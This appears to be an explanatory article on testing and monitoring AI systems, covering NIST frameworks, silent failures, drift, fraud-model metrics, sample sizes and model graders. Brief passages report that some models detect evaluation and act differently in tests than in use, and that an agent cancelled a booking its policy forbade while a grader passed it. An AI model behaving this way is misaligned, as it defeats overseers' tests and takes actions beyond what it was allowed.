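# Testing and monitoring AI systems in industry

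## What it means to test and monitor an AI system

Testing an AI system means checking whether it works before an organisation relies on it. Monitoring means continuing to check after people start using it. Software companies did both long before modern AI. AI needs further methods because its behaviour comes largely from patterns extracted from data, and engineers cannot predict from the code alone how it will handle a new case.

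### Models, systems, developers and deployers

A model is a mathematical function whose parameters a computer has fitted to data. An AI system is the model together with the data feeds, software, people and procedures through which an organisation uses it. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, makes the same distinction. It notes that the learned part is often a small share of the system, and that much of the risk comes from data dependencies, configuration and the code that joins the components. A fault in any of these can spoil the results even if the model has not changed.

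An online retailer might run three AI systems. Its fraud checker uses a predictive model, which scores or classifies cases, to give each order a probability of card fraud. Some weeks later the retailer usually learns the true outcome from whether the cardholder has disputed the payment. Its help-desk chatbot is a language-model application. The output is free text and a good answer can take many forms, so someone has to judge what the answer means. Its refund system is an agent, a language-model system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. It looks up the order, checks the refund policy and sends the money. An evaluator who reads only an agent's last message can miss loops, needless tool calls, half-finished tasks and correct answers reached through an unsafe action, as Naveed and colleagues point out. Evaluators therefore also need the trace, the recorded sequence of prompts,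 outputs, tool calls and results.

The organisation that builds an AI system is its developer, and the organisation that uses it is its deployer. EU law calls the developer the "provider". Under the AI Act definitions that the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, a firm that has someone else develop a system also counts as the provider if it markets the system or puts it into service under its own name. A retailer that writes and runs its own fraud checker is both provider and deployer. When the roles belong to different firms, knowledge about the system is split between them. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for an international standard by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how the developer of a model understands the model but seldom knows what resellers and customers will do with it, while the end user knows the requirements but lacks the technical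 insight.

### Evaluation, testing, validation and monitoring

Evaluation is the broadest term, covering any documented way of determining whether, or how far, a system meets stated criteria, using numbers or judgement. Testing is one method of evaluation that measures a characteristic by a strict, repeatable procedure, such as counting how many questions from a fixed set a system answers correctly. NIST distinguishes two goals of evaluation: verification, which checks a system against its specification, and validation, which checks it against the needs of its intended use and so requires someone who knows that use.

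A system can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose a software firm sells the retailer a program that reads suppliers' invoices, and the contract requires the correct total on 98% of typed invoices. The firm tests the program on 1,000 typed invoices, and it gets 985 totals right, which meets the specification. But 40% of the retailer's invoices arrive as phone photographs, and the program gets only 85% of those totals right. Its accuracy across all the retailer's invoices is 0.6 × 98.5% + 0.4 × 85%, or about 93%. About seven totals in every hundred are wrong, which may be too many for an accounts department that meant to stop checking by hand.

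Usage of terms such as "validation" varies, and machine-learning engineers add to the confusion by calling the data on which they tune a model the "validation set". In autumn 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, was still inviting comments on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification for *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), its draft method for designing assessments.

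Monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement of a system after it has gone into use. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sets the starting point at "at least partial working operation", so a trial with 5% of customers counts. It sorts monitoring into six categories, which range from whether the system still works as intended to its large-scale effects on people. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, monitoring means that providers collect and review experience from use to spot any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

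### Failures without error messages

Operations staff have long monitored software by tracking its response time, availability, number of requests, use of computing power and error rate. AI systems need these measurements too, but they can look normal while the system's answers get worse. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a study based on seven focus groups with practitioners, describes this as failing silently, meaning that the system makes wrong decisions without crashing.

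If one of the retailer's payment companies starts sending amounts in cents instead of euros, a 60-euro order reaches the fraud checker as 6,000. The number is valid, the model returns a score in the usual few milliseconds, and no error appears in any log. Honest customers find that the shop has refused their orders.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had a failure of this sort in August and September 2025. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes weeks of intermittently worse answers to three infrastructure bugs, and says the first user reports were hard to tell from the normal variation in feedback. One of the bugs affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and its effect grew in the last week, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2025) in *Anthropic status*.

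A hypothetical example shows why a fault like that can last a month. Suppose 10,000 people use a service each day and 1% of them complain on an ordinary day, for a total of 100 complaints. If a bug then affects 1% of users and a tenth of those complain, the expected total rises to 109. The daily count already varies by about 10 in either direction by chance, so nobody looking at the total would notice the bug.

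A failure often appears in a different part of the system from where it began. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers: data preparation, the model's processing of inputs into outputs, the steps of an agent, the computing infrastructure, and the application in which people act on the output. None of their 94 sources covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. The fraud checker's fault began in data preparation and surfaced as lost sales, so a team monitoring only the model would have found nothing wrong.

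### Why a good test result may not carry over

Most evaluation before release takes place in controlled settings, and Rao and colleagues note that even very thoroughly tested models do not always perform in the real world as their tests suggested.

The cases an AI system handles in use may differ from those it was tested on. For example, a model for reading chest X-rays can do well on images from the hospital that supplied the test data and worse at a hospital with different scanners and older patients.

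Conditions also change after a system is tested. A sales forecasting model trained on years of stable prices will become inaccurate when prices jump, even though it was accurate when it was tested. Practitioners call such changes drift, and NIST treats all evaluation results as time-bound because of them.

Language models can also give different outputs for the same input. Suppose a chatbot answers a particular question incorrectly one time in fifty. A tester who asks it once has a 98% chance of getting a right answer and recording a pass. A tester who asks ten times still has about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of getting only right answers. If 10,000 customers then ask the question, about 200 will get a wrong answer.

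Users adapt to the system. Fraudsters who discover that orders under 50 euros are rarely checked will split a large purchase into small ones. Staff adapt too. A clerk who has seen the invoice reader get 200 totals right in a row may stop checking them. The system's decisions can also distort the evidence of how well it works. For example, when the fraud checker blocks an order, the retailer never learns whether the order was honest.

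Finally, suppliers change their products. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) describes how Anthropic shipped three unrelated changes to Claude Code, its tool for programmers, in March and April 2026. Each change reached a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users complained of very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and for what. A business that had tested Claude Code in February would have had results for a product that had since changed. The AI Act covers changes by the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the Act's definitions, defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose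 for which it was assessed.

Rao and colleagues also raise a problem specific to recent models. Researchers have found that some can detect when they are being evaluated, so these models may behave differently in tests than in use. Adding more test cases of the same recognisable kind would not solve this, but measurements from real use at least record what the model does there.

### What makes a system trustworthy

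An organisation needs to know more about an AI system than its accuracy. The most widely cited list of other characteristics to consider comes from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations of any size or sector. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines seven characteristics. The last column of the table interprets those definitions and is not part of the framework.

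| Characteristic | Meaning in NIST's framework | What an evaluator can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Meets the requirements of its intended use and performs without failure for a given time | Error rates, directly, once the true outcomes are in |
| Safe | Does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment | Accidents directly, though often too few to compare; near misses and simulations as proxies |
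| Secure and resilient | Prevents unauthorised access and use; withstands unexpected events or degrades gracefully | Recovery time directly; security through proxies such as the share of trial attacks that succeed |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, which accountability presupposes | Proxies such as complete records and a named person in charge |
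| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how the system works and what an output means for its purpose | Proxies such as how well users predict the system's next output |
| Privacy-enhanced | Safeguards human autonomy, identity and dignity | Proxies such as how often a tester can extract personal data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Addresses harmful bias and discrimination, with a view to equality and equity | Gaps in error rates between subgroups directly; fairness as a whole through proxies |

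A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what the evaluator wants to know, and it can mislead. For example, equal accuracy across groups is a proxy for fairness, but a website can give two groups of customers equally accurate decisions and still be unusable for blind people. NIST similarly warns that balanced predictions do not make a system fair, and its outline acknowledges that some requirements cannot be turned into testable criteria. Even accuracy may need a proxy until outcomes are known. A bank that makes five-year loans cannot wait five years to learn whether its credit model still works, so it monitors the model's scores for shifts. Naveed and colleagues caution that such a shift does not by itself show that the predictions have become worse.

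NIST makes validity and reliability the base of the other characteristics, since a system that gives wrong answers is not worth trusting however private or well explained it is. Beyond that the characteristics can pull against each other. Where data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can lower accuracy, and an organisation may have to give up some accuracy for a model that people can interpret. Measurement can show how large such a trade-off is. Which side to favour is a decision for people, and so are the choice of metrics and the thresholds. NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* adds that each characteristic needs its own set of measurements, which can change with the context. ("SI" stands for super intelligence. NIST's *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* explains that an executive order of September 29, 2026 directed the agency to use that term in its communications.)

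The framework is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from it.

Trustworthiness is a property of a system and the organisation behind it, while trust is an attitude that people have. NIST expects good risk management to improve trustworthiness "and in turn, cultivate public trust", but public trust depends on what people notice and believe. Customers may believe a fluent chatbot that is often wrong, and fraud analysts may overrule a model that makes fewer mistakes than they do. Error rates cannot reveal either problem, so an organisation that wants to know whether people trust its system has to ask them or watch what they do with the outputs.

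### The working cycle

The practice has two origins. NIST has evaluated what it now counts as AI since the late 1960s, when it began with automated fingerprint identification. Day-to-day monitoring came from software operations. Rao and colleagues recount that by 2008 software firms were converging on DevOps, which combines development and operations and uses automated checks throughout a program's life. MLOps later extended this to machine learning, and firms have since proposed LLMOps for language models and AgentOps for agents. The literature is recent. The collection that Naveed and colleagues reviewed contains two sources up to 2017 and 94 up to 2026. Its academic sources mostly cover predictive models. All its material on how well agents carry out their tasks comes from outside the academic literature, much of it from companies that sell monitoring tools.

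Naveed and colleagues use these sources to derive six stages of monitoring: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. The retailer's fraud checker can illustrate each stage.

Defining means deciding what to measure and what to compare it with. The retailer receives 10,000 orders a day and tracks the share that the model flags as fraud. Its baseline, the reference for judging current behaviour, is the previous quarter, when the model flagged 2% of orders. It sets the warning threshold at 3%. These choices matter as much as the measurement. If the retailer had taken its baseline from a holiday season in which 3.5% of orders were suspicious, and set the threshold above that level, the same day's figures could pass as normal.

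Observing means recording each order's data, the model's score and what happened to the order. Detection then compares these records with the baseline, using a simple rule, a statistical test or, often for free text, a second language model that grades the answers. On the day the payment company switches to cents, the model flags 340 orders, or 3.4%. At the usual rate the retailer would expect about 200, give or take 14, so chance can't plausibly explain the increase.

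The system automatically alerts the person on duty. A dashboard chart would show the same information, but only to someone who happened to look at it.

People do most of the analysis. The analyst splits the orders by payment company and finds that the model has flagged 160 of the 1,000 orders that one company handles each day. It has flagged 180 of the other 9,000, the usual 2%. This suggests a problem with that company's data rather than a wave of fraud, and the raw records show amounts in cents.

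Responding means changing something. Naveed and colleagues do not count an alert as a response, because it leaves the fault in place. The retailer converts the amounts, scores the 160 orders again and releases the legitimate ones. Retraining the model, a common remedy for drift, would have been a mistake, because the model would have learned from corrupted amounts. The retailer then goes back to its definitions and adds a rule that compares each payment company's typical order value with the week before, so that the next change of units triggers a warning before the model refuses anyone.

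## Deciding what to measure and what counts as failure

The retailer caught its payment fault because someone had decided beforehand what to count, what to compare it with and how large a rise should trigger a warning. To make such decisions, a team first states what the system is for and the limits of its use, lists the harms it could do, and chooses the outcome that matters most. The team then picks measures, sets baselines and thresholds, decides which subgroups to measure separately, and names the person who acts on a warning.

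### Intended use, harms and outcomes

An insurer receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its fraud model gives each claim a probability of fraud, and claims above a threshold go to an investigator. The insurer might define the model's intended use as selecting private motor and household claims for a person to investigate. Under this definition, the model does not reject claims, and staff do not use it on commercial policies, because the developers had no commercial claims to train it on. The insurer can later check whether staff keep to these limits. A claims handler who refuses payment based on the score alone is misusing the system, however accurate the score is.

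The list of harms should cover everyone the system affects. Missed fraud costs the insurer money and eventually raises premiums. A false flag delays payment to an honest customer, who may have just lost a kitchen to a fire. If false flags fall mainly on one region or age group, the insurer may also be discriminating. A sensible goal is therefore to maximize the money saved by catching fraud, minus the cost of investigations and of the trouble they cause honest customers.

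Coworkers may disagree about which outcome to measure. In Leest and colleagues' focus groups, data scientists tended to call a model correct if its predictions matched the rates in the population, while business staff cared whether it triggered the number of actions they wanted. For example, a claims manager with enough investigators for 400 claims would see a model that flags 650 as wrong, even if the flags were justified.

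### Sensitivity, specificity and base rates

The fraud model has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80% of fraudulent claims. Its specificity is 95%, so it does not flag 95% of honest claims. In an average month, this gives the following counts.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 650 flagged claims, or about 25%, are fraudulent. This share is the model's precision. It is low because fraud is rare. There are 49 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so wrongly flagging even 5% of honest claims produces about three times as many flags as the fraudulent claims do.

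The share of fraudulent claims in the whole population is the base rate, and precision depends on it:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would be 64% if a tenth of claims were fraudulent, and 7% if one in 200 were. A vendor who tests the model on a file in which half the claims are fraudulent can truthfully report a precision of 94%. A buyer should therefore ask for the base rate of fraud in the test data.

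Accuracy, the share of all claims that the model classifies correctly, is even less helpful here. The model gets 9,470 of the 10,000 claims right (160 fraudulent and 9,310 legitimate), or 94.7%. A program that flags nothing would catch no fraud but get 9,800 right, or 98%. Accuracy gives a missed fraud and a false flag the same weight, although they are seldom equally bad.

### A threshold based on costs

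Suppose an investigation costs an insurer $50 and recovers $2,000 if the claim is fraudulent. The expected recovery is $2,000 times the probability of fraud. This exceeds $50 when the probability is above 50 / 2,000, or 2.5%, so the insurer should investigate any claim above that threshold.

The average claim, at 2%, is just below the 2.5% threshold. Investigating all 10,000 claims would cost $500,000 and recover $400,000. If the model has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity at that threshold, investigating the 650 claims it flags would cost $32,500 and recover $320,000.

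*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) derives the same rule for bank transfers, that a bank should act when the probability of fraud exceeds the cost of acting divided by the amount at stake. The threshold falls as the amount rises, from 12.5% for a $400 claim to 0.25% for a $20,000 claim, so it can make sense to investigate a large claim that is almost certainly honest.

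The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 25 of every 1,000 claims scored at 2.5% are fraudulent. Many models rank claims well but give probabilities that are too high or too low. If the actual fraud rate were half the score, each investigation at the threshold would recover $25 on average and cost $50.

The calculation must also include all the costs. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system in use at Amazon that also counts the cost of bothering an honest customer. If the insurer puts this at $100, investigating pays when 2,000p > 50 + 100(1 − p), and the threshold rises to 7.1%. The $100 is a judgement, but writing it down at least lets colleagues dispute it. The best threshold also depends on the number of investigators, so Amazon's system computes a range of good settings in advance, and managers switch between them as staffing changes.

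### The failures of a customer-service assistant

Suppose the online retailer combines its help-desk chatbot and its refund agent in one customer-service assistant, which handles 50,000 conversations a month and can look up customers' accounts. Its results don't fit a four-way table like the fraud model's, because one conversation can go wrong in several ways at once. The retailer therefore has to list the types of failure and decide how many of each it can tolerate. The limits below are illustrative.

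| Failure | Example | Monthly limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong information | Gives the return period as 60 days when it is 30 | 500 (1%) |
| Forbidden action | Refunds an item that the policy excludes | 5 |
| Missed action | Promises a refund but never issues it | 50 |
| Disclosure | Gives a caller another customer's address | 0 |
| Manipulation | Lets a customer talk it out of its rules | 5 |
| No handover | Keeps chatting with someone whose charger has caught fire | 0 |
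| Unequal service | Makes twice as many errors in Polish as in English | No gap above 1 percentage point |
| Slow service | Takes more than ten seconds to reply | 500 (1%) |

Percentages can hide the scale of a problem. A failure rate of 0.1%, which sounds small, means 50 customers a month. A limit of zero means that a single case is enough to start an inquiry, not that the retailer expects perfection.

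Separate entries matter because a conversation can go smoothly and still end in a forbidden action. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents through 2,160 customer-service conversations from a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. In one, an agent politely cancelled an airline reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel, and a language model that graded the transcript passed it. Two people labelled 120 of the conversations, judging separately whether the agent had handled the task, followed the policy and been right to change the database. They confirmed 11 forbidden changes, at least ten of which the model grader had passed. A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. Eleven cases is a small sample, and the rule relied on the benchmark's answer key, which a live service lacks. But the retailer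 can still check many refunds against the order date, amount and item type without interpreting the conversation.

### NIST's six categories of monitoring

The six categories of monitoring that Rao and colleagues derived from three workshops and 87 papers can serve as a checklist for finding the gaps in a list drawn up from memory. The measures in the last column are examples for the insurer and the retailer.

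| Category | Question | One possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of flagged claims that investigators confirm as fraud |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Share of the assistant's replies that take over ten seconds |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Share of customers who ask the same question again within a week |
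| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Share of trial attacks that obtain a forbidden refund |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and internal rules? | Share of refused claims with a recorded human decision |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Number of customers a year who drop a valid claim once an investigation begins |

The categories overlap, and some are much harder to measure than others. For functionality, the workshop participants mostly knew what they wanted to measure and asked how to do it. For compliance, they were unsure what to look for. For large-scale impacts, they asked how to define "impact".

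The checklist doesn't settle which measures a particular system needs, and practitioners complain about this. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", one workshop participant said. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports similar complaints from a survey of 91 practitioners. Setting up monitoring, which includes choosing metrics and thresholds, accounted for 31% of the difficulties they reported, although only about a third of them answered that question. The later literature review by Naveed and colleagues suggests that the problem persists because its sources offer many tools and detection techniques but little guidance on turning an organisation's requirements into a set of monitors. Nine of the 94 sources report a lack of accepted standards, and only two address it.

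### Proxies and construct validity

No log records "good service", so the retailer has to rely on proxies. Researchers call the attribute they want to measure a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of that attribute. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. The share of conversations that end without a human agent may be a valid guide to how many agents the retailer needs but a poor guide to whether customers got help.

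Suppose 40,000 of the 50,000 conversations end without a human agent, and the retailer reports that its assistant resolves 80% of problems. If 6,000 of those customers gave up or phoned the next day, the real figure is 34,000, or 68%. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls this a proxy-construct mismatch. One of its examples is a hospital that uses readmissions to measure quality of care. A low readmission rate can hide poor care, because patients who die at home are not readmitted.

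A proxy can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, as the retailer's figure leaves out the customers who gave up. It can also be affected by something irrelevant. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that fluent or wordy output can raise scores without any gain in the ability researchers want to measure.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a more careful method, borrowed from social science, in which one explicitly defines a broad concept, develops an instrument to measure it, and then takes measurements. The retailer could define good service as solving the customer's problem within the policy, so that the customer doesn't need to ask again within seven days. Its instrument could combine a count of repeat contacts with staff scores for a random sample of conversations, producing a measurement each month. Because the result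 then has a stated meaning, anyone who dislikes it can challenge the definition or the instrument.

A model grader can be consistent without being valid. In Im's experiment, the grader gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. The benchmark scores a conversation by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one.

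Even the insurer's "true outcomes" are partly a proxy. The insurer records a claim as fraudulent only if an investigator confirmed it, so a fraud that nobody investigated counts as honest, and the 80% sensitivity may be an overestimate. The insurer can correct for this by also investigating a random sample of unflagged claims. The sample has to be fairly large, because if 40 of 9,350 unflagged claims are fraudulent, investigating 500 will find about two.

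### Measures that become targets

A measure may work well until people have a reason to improve their score on it. Suppose the retailer pays its chatbot team a bonus for conversations that end without a human agent. The easiest way to earn it is to hide the "speak to a person" button. The share of these conversations rises from 80% to 90%, and more customers give up. A statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control, which is known as Goodhart's law. Participants in the NIST workshops named it as a major challenge, along with the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easiest to get.

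The insurer can raise its precision just as easily. If the fraud team flags only the 100 most blatant claims and 90 prove fraudulent, precision rises from 25% to 90%, but the team catches 90 frauds instead of 160. Reporting sensitivity alongside precision makes that drop visible. The retailer can likewise report the number of repeat contacts alongside its figure.

Outsiders also game measures. Butler and colleagues observe that fraudsters probe a system for gaps and then cluster just below its threshold for investigation. To counter this, Amazon's system gives more weight to confirmed cases near that threshold when it updates its scores.

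### Baselines, subgroups and the person who acts

A precision of 25% is better than it looks, because picking claims at random would yield only 2%. The insurer should also compare the model with whatever it used before, such as a set of handwritten rules, because that is the realistic alternative. For monitoring, the usual baseline is a past period. Naveed and colleagues advise checking any limit drawn from past data against a later period, since old patterns may no longer hold. For example, a storm can triple the number of honest claims in a week.

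Averages can also hide differences between subgroups. Suppose 980 of the 9,800 honest claims come from one coastal region, and the model flags 147 of them, or 15%. Elsewhere it flags 343 of 8,820, or 3.9%. Overall specificity is still 95%, but an honest customer on the coast is almost four times as likely to face an investigation as one elsewhere. The insurer should name such groups before it sees any results, or it may choose the ones that look good. In four of the seven focus groups run by Leest and colleagues, teams already split their figures by customer segment, such as country or type of customer.

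Finally, each measure needs an owner who can act on the results. Workshop participants asked Rao and colleagues about monitoring, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The insurer's plan could state, for example, that if the model flags more than 8% of honest claims in any region in a month, the head of claims suspends automatic referrals there and the model's developers have ten working days to explain the rise.

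## Testing before release

Once the insurer and the retailer have decided what to measure, they measure it before release on a test set, a collection of cases whose right answers or true outcomes they already know. How much they can rely on the result depends on which cases they choose, how many there are, and who or what scores them.

### Choosing the cases

The insurer should test the fraud model on its own claims, even if the developer has tested it on another company's, because a model can lose accuracy when a different organisation uses it. A sepsis model, for example, did worse at other hospitals. Results on public benchmarks also may not carry over to the insurer's claims. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft TEVV-Athlon framework as a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives.

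The test cases should also be later than the training data. If the model learned from claims filed up to December 2025, the insurer can test it on claims from January to June 2026. This matches actual use, where every claim is newer than the model. If the insurer instead split several years of claims at random, the model would be trained on some of June's claims and then tested on some of May's, and the training data would already include examples of a type of fraud that first appeared in spring. The insurer has to wait until investigators have finished with the most recent claims before using them, because an open case would count as honest.

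Leakage occurs when a model gets information during training or testing that it would not have in use. Suppose the claims file records the date a claim went to an investigator. Staff fill in this field only for suspicious claims, so a model that reads it will look almost perfect in the test and fail on new claims, where the field is always empty. Duplicates also cause leakage when they are divided between the training and test sets. If a customer filed three claims for the same burst pipe, all three should go in the same set.

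With language models, leakage usually means contamination, where the test questions were in the training data. A buyer can't inspect that data, so the best protection is to keep the questions private. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) published 112 of its benchmark's 544 questions and withheld the rest. NIST now runs a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, starting with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

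A team can also overstate its system's performance by tuning and testing it on the same cases. Suppose the retailer tries 20 sets of instructions for its assistant on the same 100 conversations, and each set has a true success rate of 90%. If their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 95% by luck, and the retailer will report a success rate about five points too high. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU. Its guidance recommends dividing the cases into a handful for exploring, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until tuning is over. The percentages are a rule of thumb, because the number of cases in each part is what matters.

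The answer key needs testing as well. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 groups of questions that most people could solve and discarded 115 for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and similar faults. A retailer that writes its test from an old copy of the returns policy will mark correct answers as failures.

When the cases of interest are rare, a test set can include more of them than a random sample would, but precision must then be corrected. To measure the fraud model's sensitivity to within five percentage points, the insurer needs about 250 fraudulent claims. At a base rate of 2%, it would have to draw 12,500 claims at random. It can instead take 250 confirmed frauds and 1,000 honest claims. Suppose the model flags 200 of the frauds and 50 of the honest claims. Its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 95%. Precision in the test set is 200 out of 250, or 80%, which is too high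 because fraud is ten times as common in the test set as in practice. The insurer corrects this by giving each honest claim a weight of 12.25, which restores the true ratio of 49 honest claims to one fraud. The 50 false flags then count as about 612, and precision falls to about 25%.

Some cases are too rare to appear reliably in a random sample. If five of the retailer's 50,000 monthly conversations are about a smoking charger, a random sample of 400 has a 96% chance of containing none of them. To test such cases, the retailer has to collect every past example, write new ones, and report the results separately from the average.

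### Sample size and uncertainty

Suppose the assistant handles 368 of 400 randomly chosen conversations correctly, or 92%. Another 400 would give a slightly different figure. The usual margin of error for a share p measured on n cases is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which here is 2.7 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 89% to 95%. If the retailer repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. To halve the margin, it would need four times as many conversations.

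Comparing two versions takes far more cases, because both results are uncertain and the difference is usually small. A common approach accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20% risk of missing a real one. The number of cases for each version is then

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The retailer needs about 3,200 conversations per version to distinguish 92% from 90%. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, notes that a two-point gap between models is often small enough to be due to chance, even on a benchmark of a few thousand questions.

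Testing both versions on the same cases makes a difference between them easier to detect, because a difficult conversation then counts against both. Suppose the new version succeeds where the old one fails in 4% of conversations, and the old one succeeds where the new one fails in 2%. The gap is still two points, but about 1,200 shared conversations are enough to detect it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such paired comparisons and recommends publishing the standard error of the difference as well as of each score.

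The margin of error is wider for subgroups because their samples are smaller. If 40 of the 400 conversations are in Polish, the margin for Polish is more than eight points. The retailer wants a gap of no more than one point between languages. To detect a gap that small, it would need around 12,000 conversations in each language, which it will probably get only once the assistant is in use.

An assistant that passes every trial can still fail often enough in use to matter. Suppose it discloses no customer's address in 300 trials. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the retailer can't rule out a rate of 1%. With 50,000 conversations a month, that would be 500 disclosures. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is approximately 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean trials.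 Building the software so that the assistant can open only the logged-in customer's account is cheaper than running that many trials.

All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. If the retailer reaches 400 by running 80 scripted conversations five times each, and the assistant gets a given script either always right or always wrong, the retailer has only 80 independent results. The margin of error is then six points, not 2.7. Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating all runs of one script as a group. According to *evalci*, they can be more than three times as large as the standard errors people usually report.

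Uncertainty also depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. NIST's *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of a publication on evaluation statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalised accuracy (performance on all questions like them). Generalised accuracy has wider intervals, because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. In NIST's data on 22 language models, some pairs can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The retailer will never see its 400 test conversations again, so it wants generalised accuracy. NIST also fits a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question. This can narrow the intervals and expose faulty questions, but it requires more assumptions.

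### Scoring free text

An exact check compares an output with a rule or a stored answer, for example to confirm that the assistant quoted the right order number or refunded the right amount. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. But a check for "30 days" fails a correct reply that says "a month from delivery if you ordered in June", and no exact check can detect whether an explanation would mislead a customer.

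People can judge that, but they need a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for each score. Without one, each grader will apply a private standard. The retailer's rubric might cover whether the reply states the policy correctly, promises anything the policy excludes, and answers the customer's question. Two people should grade some of the conversations independently, since their disagreements show which criteria are unclear. At five minutes per conversation, grading 400 takes one person about 33 hours, and someone has to repeat the grading for each new version.

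A model grader can apply the same rubric to thousands of answers overnight, but the retailer first has to compare its verdicts with people's. Raw agreement has the same weakness as accuracy: if 5% of answers are bad, a useless grader that passes everything will agree with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

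Kappa measures how much a grader agrees with people after correcting for chance. It is 0 for a grader that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect grader. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI models as graders on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a grader that agreed with people 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Doing well on one benchmark was also a poor predictor of doing well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers.

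Irrelevant factors can bias graders. The best-known bias is favouring one of two answers because of the order in which they appear. Norman and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen 3 8B, favoured one position in 69% of comparisons, although it almost always repeated its verdict when it was given the same pair again. Newer graders show little of this bias. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the order of answers and counted how many verdicts changed beyond those expected by chance. The figures were 37 and 21 in 100 for two older OpenAI models, and at most six in 100 for five models from 2026.

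In the same experiments, however, an emotional tone or an invented citation swayed the 2026 graders about as much as the older ones. Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. These models cost about a thirty-seventh as much as a 2026 language-model grader, but a typical one's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone. The rewriting may also have made those answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

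Evidence is mixed on how an answer's length affects graders' verdicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 graders. Most of the five graders in *Judging the Judges* (2026) preferred longer answers, while one preferred shorter ones. All five of Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 graders marked down a good answer when it contained padding. Norman and colleagues measured a correlation across ordinary answers, while Lukassen and colleagues measured the effect of deliberately added text, so a grader whose verdicts don't correlate with length could still mark down a padded answer.

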